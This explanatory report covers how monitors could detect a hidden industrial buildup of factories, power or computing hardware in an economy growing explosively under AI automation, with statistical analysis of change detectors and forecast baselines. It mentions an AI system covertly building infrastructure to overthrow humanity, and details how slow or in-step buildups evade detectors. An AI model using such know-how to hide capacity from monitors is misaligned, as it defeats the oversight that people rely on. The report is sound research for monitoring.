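# Detecting a hidden industrial buildup when the whole economy is growing very fast

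## What monitors would look for, and how fast the economy around it might grow

A hidden industrial buildup is an undeclared concentration of factories, power supply or computing hardware that could shift the balance of power once it is running. Inspectors have searched for such buildups before, especially nuclear and chemical plants, mostly in economies that grew by a few percent a year. If advanced AI let machines do most human work, output, electricity use and construction might grow by tens of percent a year for several years, and a dangerous complex would be built among thousands of legitimate sites going up at the same speed. No large modern economy has grown that fast, so the evidence on how to monitor one comes from theory, models, past inspections and the few industries that already grow at such a pace.

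The builder could be a state, a firm or an AI system acting on its own. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. An automated arsenal would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers, so a country with few people could build one. Davidson and Hadshar worry in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough note and wrote for the research group Forethought, that a nation leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. They add that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve it controlling new physical infrastructure.

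### The vocabulary of detection

Monitors trying to find hidden capacity (undeclared factories, power supply or computing hardware) are like a landlord who suspects a leak in a block of flats with one water meter. In this example, the tenants use about 100 cubic metres in a month without a leak. This is the baseline, the level an indicator would have if nothing were hidden. Usage varies from month to month as people go on holiday or fill paddling pools, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical variation) of 5 cubic metres. The leak, which represents the hidden capacity, adds 10 cubic metres a month.

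Suppose the landlord calls a plumber whenever the meter shows more than 110. If the readings follow a bell curve, a building with sound pipes will exceed 110 in about 2.3% of months, or roughly once every three and a half years, and the plumber will find nothing. That 2.3% is the false alarm rate. The leak raises the average reading to 110, so the meter exceeds 110 in half of all months. That 50% is the rule's statistical power, the probability of a flag when something is wrong. The detection delay is the time from the start of the leak to the first valid flag, which here averages two readings.

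Moving the line reduces one problem but worsens another. At 115, false alarms fall to about one in sixty years, but power drops to 16% and the average delay rises to more than six months. A bigger leak or a steadier meter would help more, because either would raise the signal-to-noise ratio, which here is 10 divided by 5.

The landlord also has a baseline in her old bills, because the flats and tenants are the same as last year. If the building doubled in size every year, and builders added floors faster than anyone recorded them, a reading of 130 could come from a burst pipe or six new bathrooms. How badly this problem would affect real monitors depends on how fast the economy around them grows, and published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of twenty or more.

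### How fast an automated economy could grow

Explosive growth means that total output grows by tens of percent a year or more for several years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, sets a threshold: world output must exceed its previous peak by 30% within a year. Using the previous peak excludes rebounds after a crash. The 30% threshold is about ten times the growth rate of today's richest economies.

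The argument that AI could make the economy grow that fast rests on replacing workers. A factory owner who doubles the number of machines today gains little, because nobody is free to run the second set. According to Binder, this is why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out capital. Once robots and chips can do the work, labor can be manufactured too. Output can then go into building capacity that builds still more capacity, and the limit on growth becomes how fast factories, machines and power plants can reproduce themselves. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who surveyed growth theory on the question, similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, whereas automating research might not do so on its own.

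Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts numbers on this limit. The raw material is the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, together with official figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. A dollar of output can go to five uses: inputs that other industries use up, replacement of worn-out capital, new capital, household consumption, and exports. Binder sets the last two to zero and requires all 398 industries to grow at one common rate, g. What remains is a balance:

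x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The vector x lists the output of each industry. Per dollar of output, A gives the goods that each industry uses up, D the capital it must replace each year, and K the capital it must own. One mix of industries satisfies the equation with every output positive, and its g is the fastest growth rate the whole system can sustain. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. In an economy with a single industry, if $100 of machines can make $60 of new machines a year after covering inputs and repairs, the stock of machines grows at a rate of 0.6 a year.

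Binder's central estimates of the growth rate are 0.56 a year if plants keep their present hours and 0.79 if they run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation. These rates compound continuously, so 0.56 means 75% growth over twelve months and 0.79 means 120%. The table shows how the estimate changes as Binder adds each burden, with twelve-month growth in brackets.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Plants run as now | Plants run around the clock |
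|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 (84%) | 0.85 (134%) |
| Robots and computing replace labour at estimated cost | 0.56 (75%) | 0.79 (120%) |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 0.51 (67%) | 0.70 (101%) |
| Equipment takes a month and structures six months to enter use | 0.45 (57%) | 0.59 (80%) |
| Households consume part of the output | 0.23 (26%) | 0.32 (38%) |

In the bottom row, with present working hours and ordinary saving, a fully automated economy grows by 26% a year, a little under the 30% line. Whether growth turns explosive therefore depends heavily on how much the owners of the machines choose to reinvest, which can't be determined from an input-output table. Binder expects competition to push reinvestment up. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second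 after two years.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold rise in robot prices and computing needs cuts the around-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, at which the economy would still double in a year and a half. That is a substantial drop, though Binder's later essay says a tenfold rise in the price of robots and chips would make no significant difference. The third part of the paper assumes that industries can drop office space, build cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and return to older production methods that used less capital, some of them from 1947. This raises the central estimate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Binder calls this part a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainties, and it deserves less weight than the first part.

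All these rates assume full automation and an economy already rebuilt around growth. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from 1.1% of US output to about 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. The present economy cannot start at full speed because it makes too few of the capital goods needed for expansion. Binder models the changeover and finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, which is growth of 19% a year at first and 41% later. Electricity grows slowly compared with other industries because it is already large and needs a great deal of capital to expand. Other industries, especially robot-making, grow much faster from a small base. Monitors would have a few years of slower, though still very fast, growth in electricity before the explosive phase.

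Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar speed with a shorter argument. They expect growth to happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold through better workers, better-run firms and former office staff moving into manual jobs. Robots then take over physical work and build more robots. In the last stage, the number of very small machines could double in days or weeks, a limit they infer from how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply.

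Davidson and Hadshar try two calculations for the middle stage. The first uses US manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment. That suggests a doubling time of about two years, or one year if plants run day and night under better management. The second uses a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Robots also need new factories, and the cost of building them quickly lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, before savings on human labour shorten it again. The main text gives a doubling time of "the order of a year", while the appendix gives "a few years". The agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first calculation.

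### Reasons to expect slower growth

Most economists don't expect growth to be very fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical economist expected US output to grow by about 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even assuming this scenario came true, their median growth forecast was 3.5%, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%.

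Several of their reasons concern how long new technology takes to affect the economy. Electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity. Power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build, and firms take years to fit new tools into their work. Some respondents pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, and others expected ageing populations and trade wars to offset part of the gain.

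The survey's respondents supposed robots that could do almost everything, and they still forecast 3.5% growth. That makes it hard to accept Binder's claim that a forecast of slow growth is a forecast that full automation will not happen. The dispute is therefore also about what happens between a machine being able to do a job and actually doing it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on capability.

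Binder answers that slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years without preventing it, and that the few tasks that resist automation would limit growth only late in the process. If people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because workers replaced by machines elsewhere can all move to that task. The arithmetic is right, but the argument is less persuasive when the missing step is a permit or a grid connection, which extra workers do not speed up much. Binder concedes that regulation would slow the build-out, but doubts that every country would maintain it, because any country that allowed the robots would grow vastly richer.

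Limited natural resources are another reason to doubt that the economy could grow so fast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* stresses how hard rich countries already work to sustain 3% a year, and treats this as a reason to doubt much higher rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that scarcity would slow growth considerably but not stop it. If all mining and drilling needed ten times the capital, the around-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.32. Oil is the tightest constraint, since building an economy four times as large would use most of what is left. The rate would be 0.50 for an economy run on nuclear power and 0.45 for one run on solar panels and batteries.

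The economists and Binder disagree partly because they measure different things. The economists forecast gross domestic product, which values goods at their prices. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it to GDP, because goods would get cheaper as machines made more of them. Steel output could double while measured GDP rose far less. Physical output matters more to monitors, since a hidden plant is built from steel and concrete and uses electricity.

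None of this yields a probability. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum pointed out that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* is cautious for a related reason: the prediction applies growth models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. Monitors can still plan for fast growth, because a method that copes with 50% growth should generally cope with 3%, and there is no reason to expect the reverse.

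### Growth at the end of 2026

So far the economy as a whole has grown at its old pace. Official and private forecasts for US growth in 2030 are near 2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The country last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data centre construction has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom around it. The direct effect is small for such a large building programme because most of the money is spent on imports.

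The world's stock of AI computing hardware tripled during 2025, according to an estimate in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures the stock in H100-equivalents, each equal in performance to one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power.

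Growth has slowed a little since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. When additions grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of the total approaches the same rate, so growth in total capacity should be settling between 2.5-fold and threefold a year. The newest figure, a headline of 18 November 2026 on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, is consistent with this: computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Even 2.5-fold growth corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, faster than the 0.79 that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy working around the clock.

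Some of this growth comes from better chips rather than more chips. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more units in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power of those shipments doubled. A monitor who counts chips or megawatts will therefore measure slower growth than one who counts computing power.

Nobody knows the total precisely, either. Epoch AI estimates it from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of the 90% ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* database extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. The database counts delivered chips, whether or not they are switched on, and leaves out the smaller designers. A single site is easy to miss in a total that large and uncertain. In September 2024, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records, Colossus 1, held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.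 An undeclared copy of it would have made up less than 1% of the world's stock in January 2026. A stock of that size, growing 2.5-fold a year, adds the equivalent of another Colossus 1 in under three days.

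## Why change detectors lose power when the baseline grows

The landlord who calls a plumber at 110 cubic metres is using a change detector, a rule that watches a series of readings and signals when their pattern changes. Statisticians developed such rules largely for factory quality control, where readings stay near a fixed level while the machines run properly. In an explosively growing economy, the level of legitimate activity keeps rising, and the errors in measuring it usually grow too. A small model can estimate how much this reduces detection power.

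### A fixed amount hidden in a growing total

Imagine a country with a legitimate electricity load of 500 gigawatts (GW). Monitors read the total load once a year, and for now they know the baseline, B, exactly. It grows at a rate g. Each reading misses the truth by about 2% of B in either direction, and one year's error has no bearing on the next. An error that stays a constant percentage of the quantity measured is a proportional error, and s stands for the percentage. Somewhere in the country an undeclared complex draws a constant 5 GW, which is the hidden capacity, H. The signal-to-noise ratio of the first reading is

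H / (sB) = 5 / (0.02 × 500) = 0.5

The complex therefore raises the first reading by half a standard deviation. If the monitors flag any reading more than two standard deviations above the baseline, as the landlord did, they have a 7% chance of catching the complex in the first year and the same 2.3% false alarm rate.

More readings should help, because random errors partly cancel and the hidden load does not. The best combination of independent readings gives more weight to the clearer ones, and its signal-to-noise ratio is the square root of the sum of their squared ratios. With a flat baseline, every reading has a ratio of 0.5, so n readings together give 0.5 × √n. That is two standard deviations after 16 years and three after 36, and it keeps rising as long as monitoring continues.

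With a growing baseline, each ratio is smaller than the one before by a factor of 1 + g. The squares then form a series with a finite sum:

0.5² × [1 + 1/(1+g)² + 1/(1+g)⁴ + …] = 0.5² / [1 − 1/(1+g)²]

At 40% growth, the terms in the first bracket add up to 2.04, so all the readings the monitors will ever take provide about as much evidence as two readings like the first. Together they reach only 0.71 standard deviations. At 3% growth, the terms add up to 17.4 and the readings together reach 2.09 standard deviations. The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates. Its third column assumes that the monitors could wait for every future reading and then use a threshold of two standard deviations to flag a buildup.

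| Growth of the baseline per year | All future readings together, in standard deviations | Chance of a flag | Constant hidden load that would reach three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 100% | any |
| 3% | 2.09 | 53% | 7 GW |
| 10% | 1.20 | 21% | 12 GW |
| 19% | 0.92 | 14% | 16 GW |
| 40% | 0.71 | 10% | 21 GW |
| 75% | 0.61 | 8% | 25 GW |

Most of the loss occurs well before growth turns explosive. The 19% row matches electricity growth early in Binder's changeover to an automated economy, when more than half of the evidence available at 3% is already lost. The later acceleration to 41% removes comparatively little.

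Reading the meter more often would help if the errors stayed independent. With twelve independent readings a year, each with a 2% error, the total at 40% growth rises from 0.71 to 2.1, about the same as with yearly readings at 3% growth. But errors in consecutive months are seldom independent. If the monitors have overlooked a class of private generators, or use a wrong factor to convert satellite heat readings into megawatts, the same error recurs every month and averaging does not remove it. Official figures also arrive late and are revised after publication.

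The result depends on the error growing in proportion to the baseline. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay, 2012) studies a milder case in which the variance is proportional to the mean, so the typical error grows only with the square root of the baseline. This would happen if the error came from many small, unrelated mistakes, such as one at each meter. Under that rule, the hidden 5 GW reaches 0.94 standard deviations at 40% growth and 2.93 at 3%. That is better than under proportional error, but the total is still finite. Evidence would accumulate without limit only if the error stayed constant in gigawatts while the economy grew. Proportional error is probably closer to the truth for national totals, because mistakes in a growth forecast or a conversion factor scale with whatever they multiply.

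### A buildup that outgrows the economy

A complex that stayed at 5 GW would also matter less each year as everyone else expanded. A builder who wants a decisive advantage has to grow faster than the rest of the economy, and that changes the arithmetic in the monitors' favour. Let the hidden capacity grow at a continuous rate h and the baseline at g. The signal-to-noise ratio then rises at the rate h − g, and a rule that flags at k standard deviations fires after

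t = ln(ksB / H) / (h − g)

where B and H are the starting values. Suppose that the hidden capacity starts at 0.1% of the baseline, that s is still 2%, and that monitors wait for three standard deviations. The ratio in the brackets is 60 and its logarithm is 4.1. If the complex grows faster than the economy by 0.1 a year, the flag comes after 41 years. A difference of 0.3 shortens this to 14 years, and a difference of 1.0 to about 4.

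Baseline growth matters here only through the difference between the complex's growth rate and the economy's. A difference of 1.0 is very hard to achieve. If the economy is growing by 40% a year, the complex has to become 3.8 times as large every year. That is a continuous rate of 1.34, well above Binder's figure of 0.79 for a fully automated economy running around the clock. A small complex could exceed 0.79 for a while by buying machines from outside, but four years is a long time to sustain that. Monitors who rely on a national total should therefore treat the four-year delay as close to the best case.

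A growing baseline also lets the complex get larger before it is flagged. The rule fires when H equals ksB, which is 6% of the baseline at any growth rate. In an economy that stays at 500 GW, that is 30 GW. If the baseline instead grows from 500 GW by 40% a year for 4.1 years, it reaches nearly 2,000 GW, and the complex reaches about 119 GW before the rule fires. That is four times as much industry as in the static economy, with the same rule and the same percentage error.

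### Adding up weak evidence

A rule that judges each reading alone throws away whatever the previous readings suggested. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced an alternative, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which *SPC slides 7*, a set of lecture notes on quality control, describes as a running total of deviations from the target. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes*, write it in a compact form. After each new reading Xₙ, the total W becomes

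Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[p₁(Xₙ) / p₀(Xₙ)])

Here p₁ is the probability of the reading if the change has happened, and p₀ is its probability if it has not. A reading that fits the change better raises the total, W, and one that fits the old state better lowers it. The rule signals a change when W passes a set threshold.

In the block of flats, the leak raises the average reading by two standard deviations. The formula then adds 2z − 2 to the total each month, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the meter exceeds 100 cubic metres. A month at 110 adds 2, a month at 105 leaves the total unchanged, and a month at 100 subtracts 2, but the total never falls below zero. Without that floor, years of normal readings would build up a large negative balance, which a real leak would have to offset before anyone noticed it.

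Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how good such a rule can be. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Lorden's work, this was the first theory of change detection built on the worst case. Lorden considered every rule whose average wait for a false alarm is at least a given length, and asked which of them has the shortest average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment. As false alarms become rare, Page's rule comes as close to the optimum as any. Its delay is approximately

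delay ≈ |log α| / D

where α is the false alarm rate per reading and D is the average information per reading. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one reading can distinguish the changed state from the old one. When the readings follow a bell curve and the change only shifts its centre, D is half the square of the signal-to-noise ratio.

The leak has a ratio of 2, so D is also 2. If the landlord accepts one false alarm in about sixty years of monthly readings, |log α| is 6.6 and the running total detects the leak in a little over three months. The simple rule of calling when a reading is above 115 has the same false alarm rate but takes more than six months.

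D is proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so halving that ratio quadruples the delay. For 5 GW hidden in a flat load of 500 GW, D is 0.125, and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand gives a delay of 55 yearly readings. The formula overstates the delay for an anomaly this faint, because it is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, but a well-tuned running total would still take about thirty years to detect it.

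### Evidence that fades and evidence that grows

Lorden's formula assumes that every reading after the change is equally informative, which is false for a complex of fixed size in a growing economy. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) relaxes this assumption. The readings before the change must still be steady and their behaviour known, but afterwards they may drift. The delay is then roughly the time it takes for the total information from the readings after the change to reach |log α|, which reduces to Lorden's formula when each of these readings contributes the same D.

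Monitors can put the electricity example into this form by dividing each reading by the expected baseline. Without a hidden buildup, the readings then scatter around 1 with an error of 2% every year, however fast the economy grows. The hidden 5 GW appears as an excess that shrinks from 1% in the first year to 0.7% in the second and 0.5% in the third.

Liang and colleagues assume that the total information grows without limit, and faster than the logarithm of the number of readings. This condition fails even if the information in the nth reading shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. At 40% growth, the information from the hidden 5 GW shrinks much faster, by almost half every year, and the total never exceeds 0.26. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand requires 6.9. At 3% growth the total levels off at 2.2, which is also too low. A rule with such rare false alarms may still catch the complex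 through a lucky early reading. Otherwise it will probably raise no alarm until random error triggers one, as would happen if there were no complex.

The same limit applies when monitors want to know only whether a hidden complex exists, not when it appeared. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory of tests for this question, in which an observer keeps taking readings until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses. The standard test remains close to optimal for data that drift, again provided that the evidence grows faster than the logarithm. Liang and colleagues note that the test performs extremely poorly when the evidence grows only as fast as the logarithm.

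Liang and colleagues analyze an anomaly that outgrows the baseline. After the change, the average reading grows exponentially at a rate θ per reading, while the error stays constant. The delay then depends on the logarithm of |log α|, where α is the false alarm rate, so lowering α adds very little delay. Lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the delay for a constant anomaly, but adds only about 0.35/θ readings for the growing one, which is less than one reading if θ is 0.4. In their simulation, θ is 0.4 and the average starts at a thousandth of the typical error, and the formula gives a delay of about 20 readings.

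In the same simulations, a detector that used only the last 12 readings did almost as well on the growing anomaly as one that used 100, because nearly all the evidence lies in the latest data. Short windows did clearly worse when the anomaly slowly faded. Monitors who keep only recent data would therefore lose the most power on fading anomalies, which are already the hardest for them to detect.

Liang and colleagues also tested their detector on real COVID-19 data, using daily new cases as a share of the population in Wayne County in Michigan, New York City, and Hamilton County in Ohio. They estimated the baseline from the 20 days up to 14 June 2021, when case numbers were low and fairly flat, and began monitoring the next day with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. The detector was not told in advance how steeply a new wave would rise, so it searched over a range of possible curves.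 In all three places the statistic stayed near zero for weeks, then rose sharply and crossed the alarm threshold around late July.

This result is encouraging for monitors who face a buildup that grows much faster than its surroundings. But the test was close to the easiest version of the problem, because the background stayed constant, the anomaly multiplied, and a new reading arrived every day. The model of the wave does not meet the authors' growth condition, since infections eventually recede, though the authors reasonably expect the rule to work while cases are still rising. The test provides no evidence about a background that is growing exponentially.

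### Not knowing how fast the economy should grow

So far we have assumed that the monitors know the baseline exactly. In practice they would have to forecast it, and when growth is fast, a modest error in the growth rate leads to a large error in the forecast load. Suppose they expect the load to grow by 40% a year, give or take 5 percentage points. If the true figure is 45%, the baseline after a year is 725 GW instead of 700 GW, and the forecast is off by about 3.6%. That 25 GW error is five times the hidden load, and it grows to 71 GW after two years. In an economy growing by 3%, forecasters who are off by half a point are wrong about the load by only about 0.5% after a year.

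A mistaken growth rate does more damage than a random misreading of the same size, because it compounds in one direction while random errors cancel over time. It is also hard to distinguish from a hidden buildup. A total 3% above forecast could equally be due to a hidden complex or an unexpectedly productive year, and monitors cannot tell which from further readings of the same total.

Hou and colleagues' method is for monitors who know only the limits within which normal and anomalous readings may drift. They design the detector for the least favourable combination, which for a hidden buildup is the highest normal baseline and the weakest anomaly worth finding. The detector performs at least as well against every other combination within those limits. They applied it to COVID-19 counts from different parts of the United States and to signals from aircraft approaching an airport near Pittsburgh.

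Such a guarantee requires the weakest anomaly to stand out above the highest honest baseline, and in the electricity example it does not. A country that grew by 40% and hides 5 GW shows a load of 705 GW, while an honest country that grew by 45% shows 725 GW. A detector that tolerates the honest country's load therefore cannot flag the country hiding 5 GW. Even with perfect meters, the hidden load would have to exceed 25 GW to stand out after one year.

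Monitors might prefer to learn the normal pattern from the data. Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, develops a test for cases where the average and spread of the readings are unknown both before and after the change. It compares every possible way of splitting the series into an earlier and a later part. Ross warns that naive estimates of the unknown quantities can lead to poor performance. He starts monitoring only after the twentieth reading because changes are hard to detect with fewer. With one reading a year, an economy growing by 40% a year would by then be more than 800 times as large. Monthly readings would shorten the wait to 20 months, but the economy would still grow by 75% in that time. Ross's test also assumes a constant average between changes, so monitors would first have to remove the growth trend, which brings back the problem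 of estimating it.

When the baseline is uncertain, another approach is to fix the acceptable detection delay first and then look for the rule with the fewest false alarms, as Mei (2006) does in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*. This suits monitors who know how soon a buildup would become decisive. But it adds no evidence, so when evidence is scarce, monitors get many false alarms instead of a late detection.

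### Baselines that absorb the buildup

Updating the forecast with each new reading helps when the growth rate is uncertain, but it can also make a real change harder to detect. Quality engineers have long done something similar with processes in which each measurement resembles the last. They forecast the next reading from recent ones and plot the forecast error, called the residual, on a control chart, which signals when the residual strays too far from zero. After a real change, the forecasts adjust to the new level and the residuals shrink back towards zero even though the cause has not been corrected, an effect known as forecast recovery.

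Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), in *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, measured how much detection power is lost when the forecast adapts to a shift. In their simplest model, each reading equals a constant, plus a fraction φ of the previous reading, plus random error. When the process suddenly shifts by an amount c, the first residual contains all of c, because the forecast is based on a reading from before the shift. From the second reading onwards, the forecast includes φc of the shift, so only (1 − φ)c remains in the residual. With φ at 0.95, that is 5% of the original shift.

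They then simulated a shift as large as the typical random error, 10,000 times for each model, with charts set to give one false alarm every 300 readings on average. With φ at 0.95, a chart that judges each residual alone took an average of 290 readings to signal, barely faster than the 300 expected with no shift. A chart that averages recent residuals took 194, and a combination of the two took 242. With φ at 0.475, the same three charts took 119, 21 and 29 readings. The averaging chart is clearly better when some of the shift remains in the residuals, but it cannot recover a shift that the forecasts have almost completely absorbed.

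A change is therefore most likely to be detected at the very start. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) describes how charts based on residuals have a high probability of catching a shift at the first reading after it, and how that probability drops immediately afterwards. A buildup that begins gradually produces no large jump at the first reading, because each year's increase is small, and by the next year that increase has become part of the baseline.

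This problem would be severe for economic monitors. Suppose they forecast this year's load by adding 40% to last year's reading. Last year's reading already included the hidden complex, so the forecast does too. If the complex grows in step with the economy, it raises the load above the forecast only in its first year. If it stays at 5 GW, the forecast includes 7 GW for it, so the load comes in 2 GW below the forecast instead of above it.

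A complex that outgrows the economy remains visible only through its gain over the past year. The forecast also includes the 2% error of the previous reading, which raises the typical residual to 2.8%, so a flag at three standard deviations requires a residual of 8.5%. If a complex starts at 0.1% of the baseline and outgrows the economy by 1.0 a year, this rule catches it after about five years, when it accounts for 12% of the total load. With a known baseline, the monitors caught it after four years, at about 6%. If it outgrows the economy by only 0.1 a year, the rule does not flag it until it accounts for more than four-fifths of the country's electricity.

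Missing one hidden plant would also make the next one harder to find. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) analyses a detector that compares the data before and after each possible change. If the detector misses one change, its reference data mix old and new conditions, which makes the next change harder to detect.

Monitors could freeze the baseline at a date when they were confident that nothing was hidden. A frozen baseline cannot absorb a buildup, but its accuracy depends entirely on the growth forecast. If forecast growth is 40% a year, with the same uncertainty of 5 percentage points, the baseline would be off by 11% after three years. Updating it each year keeps this error from accumulating, but the baseline then absorbs slow buildups and monitors miss them. Monitors can compromise when growth is 3%, because a baseline that is a few years old is still fairly accurate. At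 40% growth, however, the forecast error exceeds the 2% measurement error within the first year.

### Logarithms, minimum sizes and resets

Taking logarithms is a sensible first step because it turns growth at a constant percentage into a straight line and proportional errors into constant ones. This keeps a detector from treating ordinary compounding as an acceleration, and it lets monitors use methods that require steady noise. But it does not strengthen the signal. On a logarithmic scale, an excess of 5 GW appears as about 0.01 when the baseline is 500 GW and about 0.005 when it is 1,000 GW, so the excess still shrinks as the baseline grows. Some monitors might go further and watch the yearly change in the logarithm, which is the growth rate. That removes the need to know the level, but it is equivalent to forecasting from last year's reading, and it absorbs slow buildups in the same way.

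*Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (Yoshizawa, 2022) provides some experimental evidence of this loss of power in a widely used Bayesian detector. The detector keeps updating the probability that the present stretch of data began one reading ago, two readings ago, and so on, and reports a change when a short stretch becomes much more likely than a long one. Its initial assumptions centre on the level at which the series began. As the series moves away from that level, the predictions for a new stretch become flatter, and the detector can no longer distinguish a change from a continuation. On Russian COVID-19 data from 2020, its signals clustered where case numbers were near their starting level or rising sharply.

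Yoshizawa resets the detector after each change it finds and measures later readings from the new level. In one test, the average jumped after every ten readings, nearly always upwards and by ten times the random error. Yoshizawa scored the results with the F-score, which combines the share of changes caught with the share of signals that were right and reaches 1 for a perfect result. The original detector scored 0.13 and missed about four of the nine changes. The version with resets scored 0.76 and missed almost none. On the differences between successive readings, the version with resets scored only 0.29 and missed about four changes. A jump in level produces just one unusual value in a series of differences, so a detector that misses that value can't catch the jump later.

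Resets would help monitors in a country where large, declared projects repeatedly move the load to a new level, but they are less suited to finding a gradual buildup. In a test where the slope of the series changed and the level kept rising, the version with resets scored 0.46, which was better than the original's 0.22 but still poor. The slopes in that test changed by about twenty times the random error, whereas the hidden 5 GW is half the random error. A reset also makes the current level the new baseline, which then includes any hidden capacity already running.

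Another repair addresses false alarms from changes too small to matter. With enough data, an ordinary test will detect such changes, and a fast-growing economy would produce them constantly. *Detecting Relevant Changes in the Mean of Non-Stationary Processes* (Dette and Wu, 2018) instead presents a test of whether the average has moved from its starting value by more than a chosen amount, for more than a chosen share of the period. The observer can set the amount as a percentage. The method allows the average to drift smoothly and the errors to change over time, which is realistic for economic data. But it examines a completed record and is not designed to raise an alarm as readings arrive.

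Monitors would also have to apply the minimum size to readings divided by the forecast baseline, since at 40% growth the raw load passes any reasonable minimum within a year. Setting the minimum at 5%, above the forecast error, avoids most false alarms but leaves a complex that adds 1% unreported. A minimum of 0.5% could catch that complex, but an ordinary forecast error would exceed it too. A minimum size helps monitors decide which changes deserve an inspector's time, but it can't separate a small hidden complex from an error in the growth forecast.

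None of these methods changes the ratio H/(sB), and monitors have more to gain from changing it directly. They could reduce s with better meters, or reduce B by watching a smaller part of the economy. In a region with a load of 20 GW and the same 2% error, the hidden 5 GW raises the first reading by 12.5 standard deviations instead of 0.5. Even if the region's load grows by 40% a year, the excess stays above three standard deviations for five yearly readings. But a 500 GW country contains 25 such regions, and each can raise false alarms.

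## Nowcasts and proxies in a fast-growing economy

Monitors need to know how large the legitimate economy is today, whether they watch one region or a whole country. Official statistics lag by some months, and statisticians keep revising them. Central banks have the same problem when they set interest rates, so many of them use nowcasts, which estimate the economy's present state before the official figures come out.

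### How a nowcast works

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York launched its nowcast in April 2016. It estimates how fast US output is growing in the current quarter, and the bank updates it every Friday as new data come in. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) lists the 35 series behind it, which include job numbers, factory orders, retail sales, building permits, exports and surveys of business managers. The data arrive at different times. Manufacturers answer surveys about April during April, April's employment figures come out in early May, and the first official estimate of output for April to June comes out at the end of July.

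The nowcast uses a dynamic factor model, which assumes that a few unobserved forces move most of the series together. A month with more jobs, more orders and more exports is then probably a month in which output grew. For each month t, the model has the form

yₜ = μ + ιgₜ + Λfₜ + eₜ

The vector y contains the readings of all the series, and μ contains their long-run averages. The trend growth rate is g, and ι adds it only to the output series. The vector f contains the common factors, and Λ contains how strongly each factor moves each series. The remainder, e, is specific to each series.

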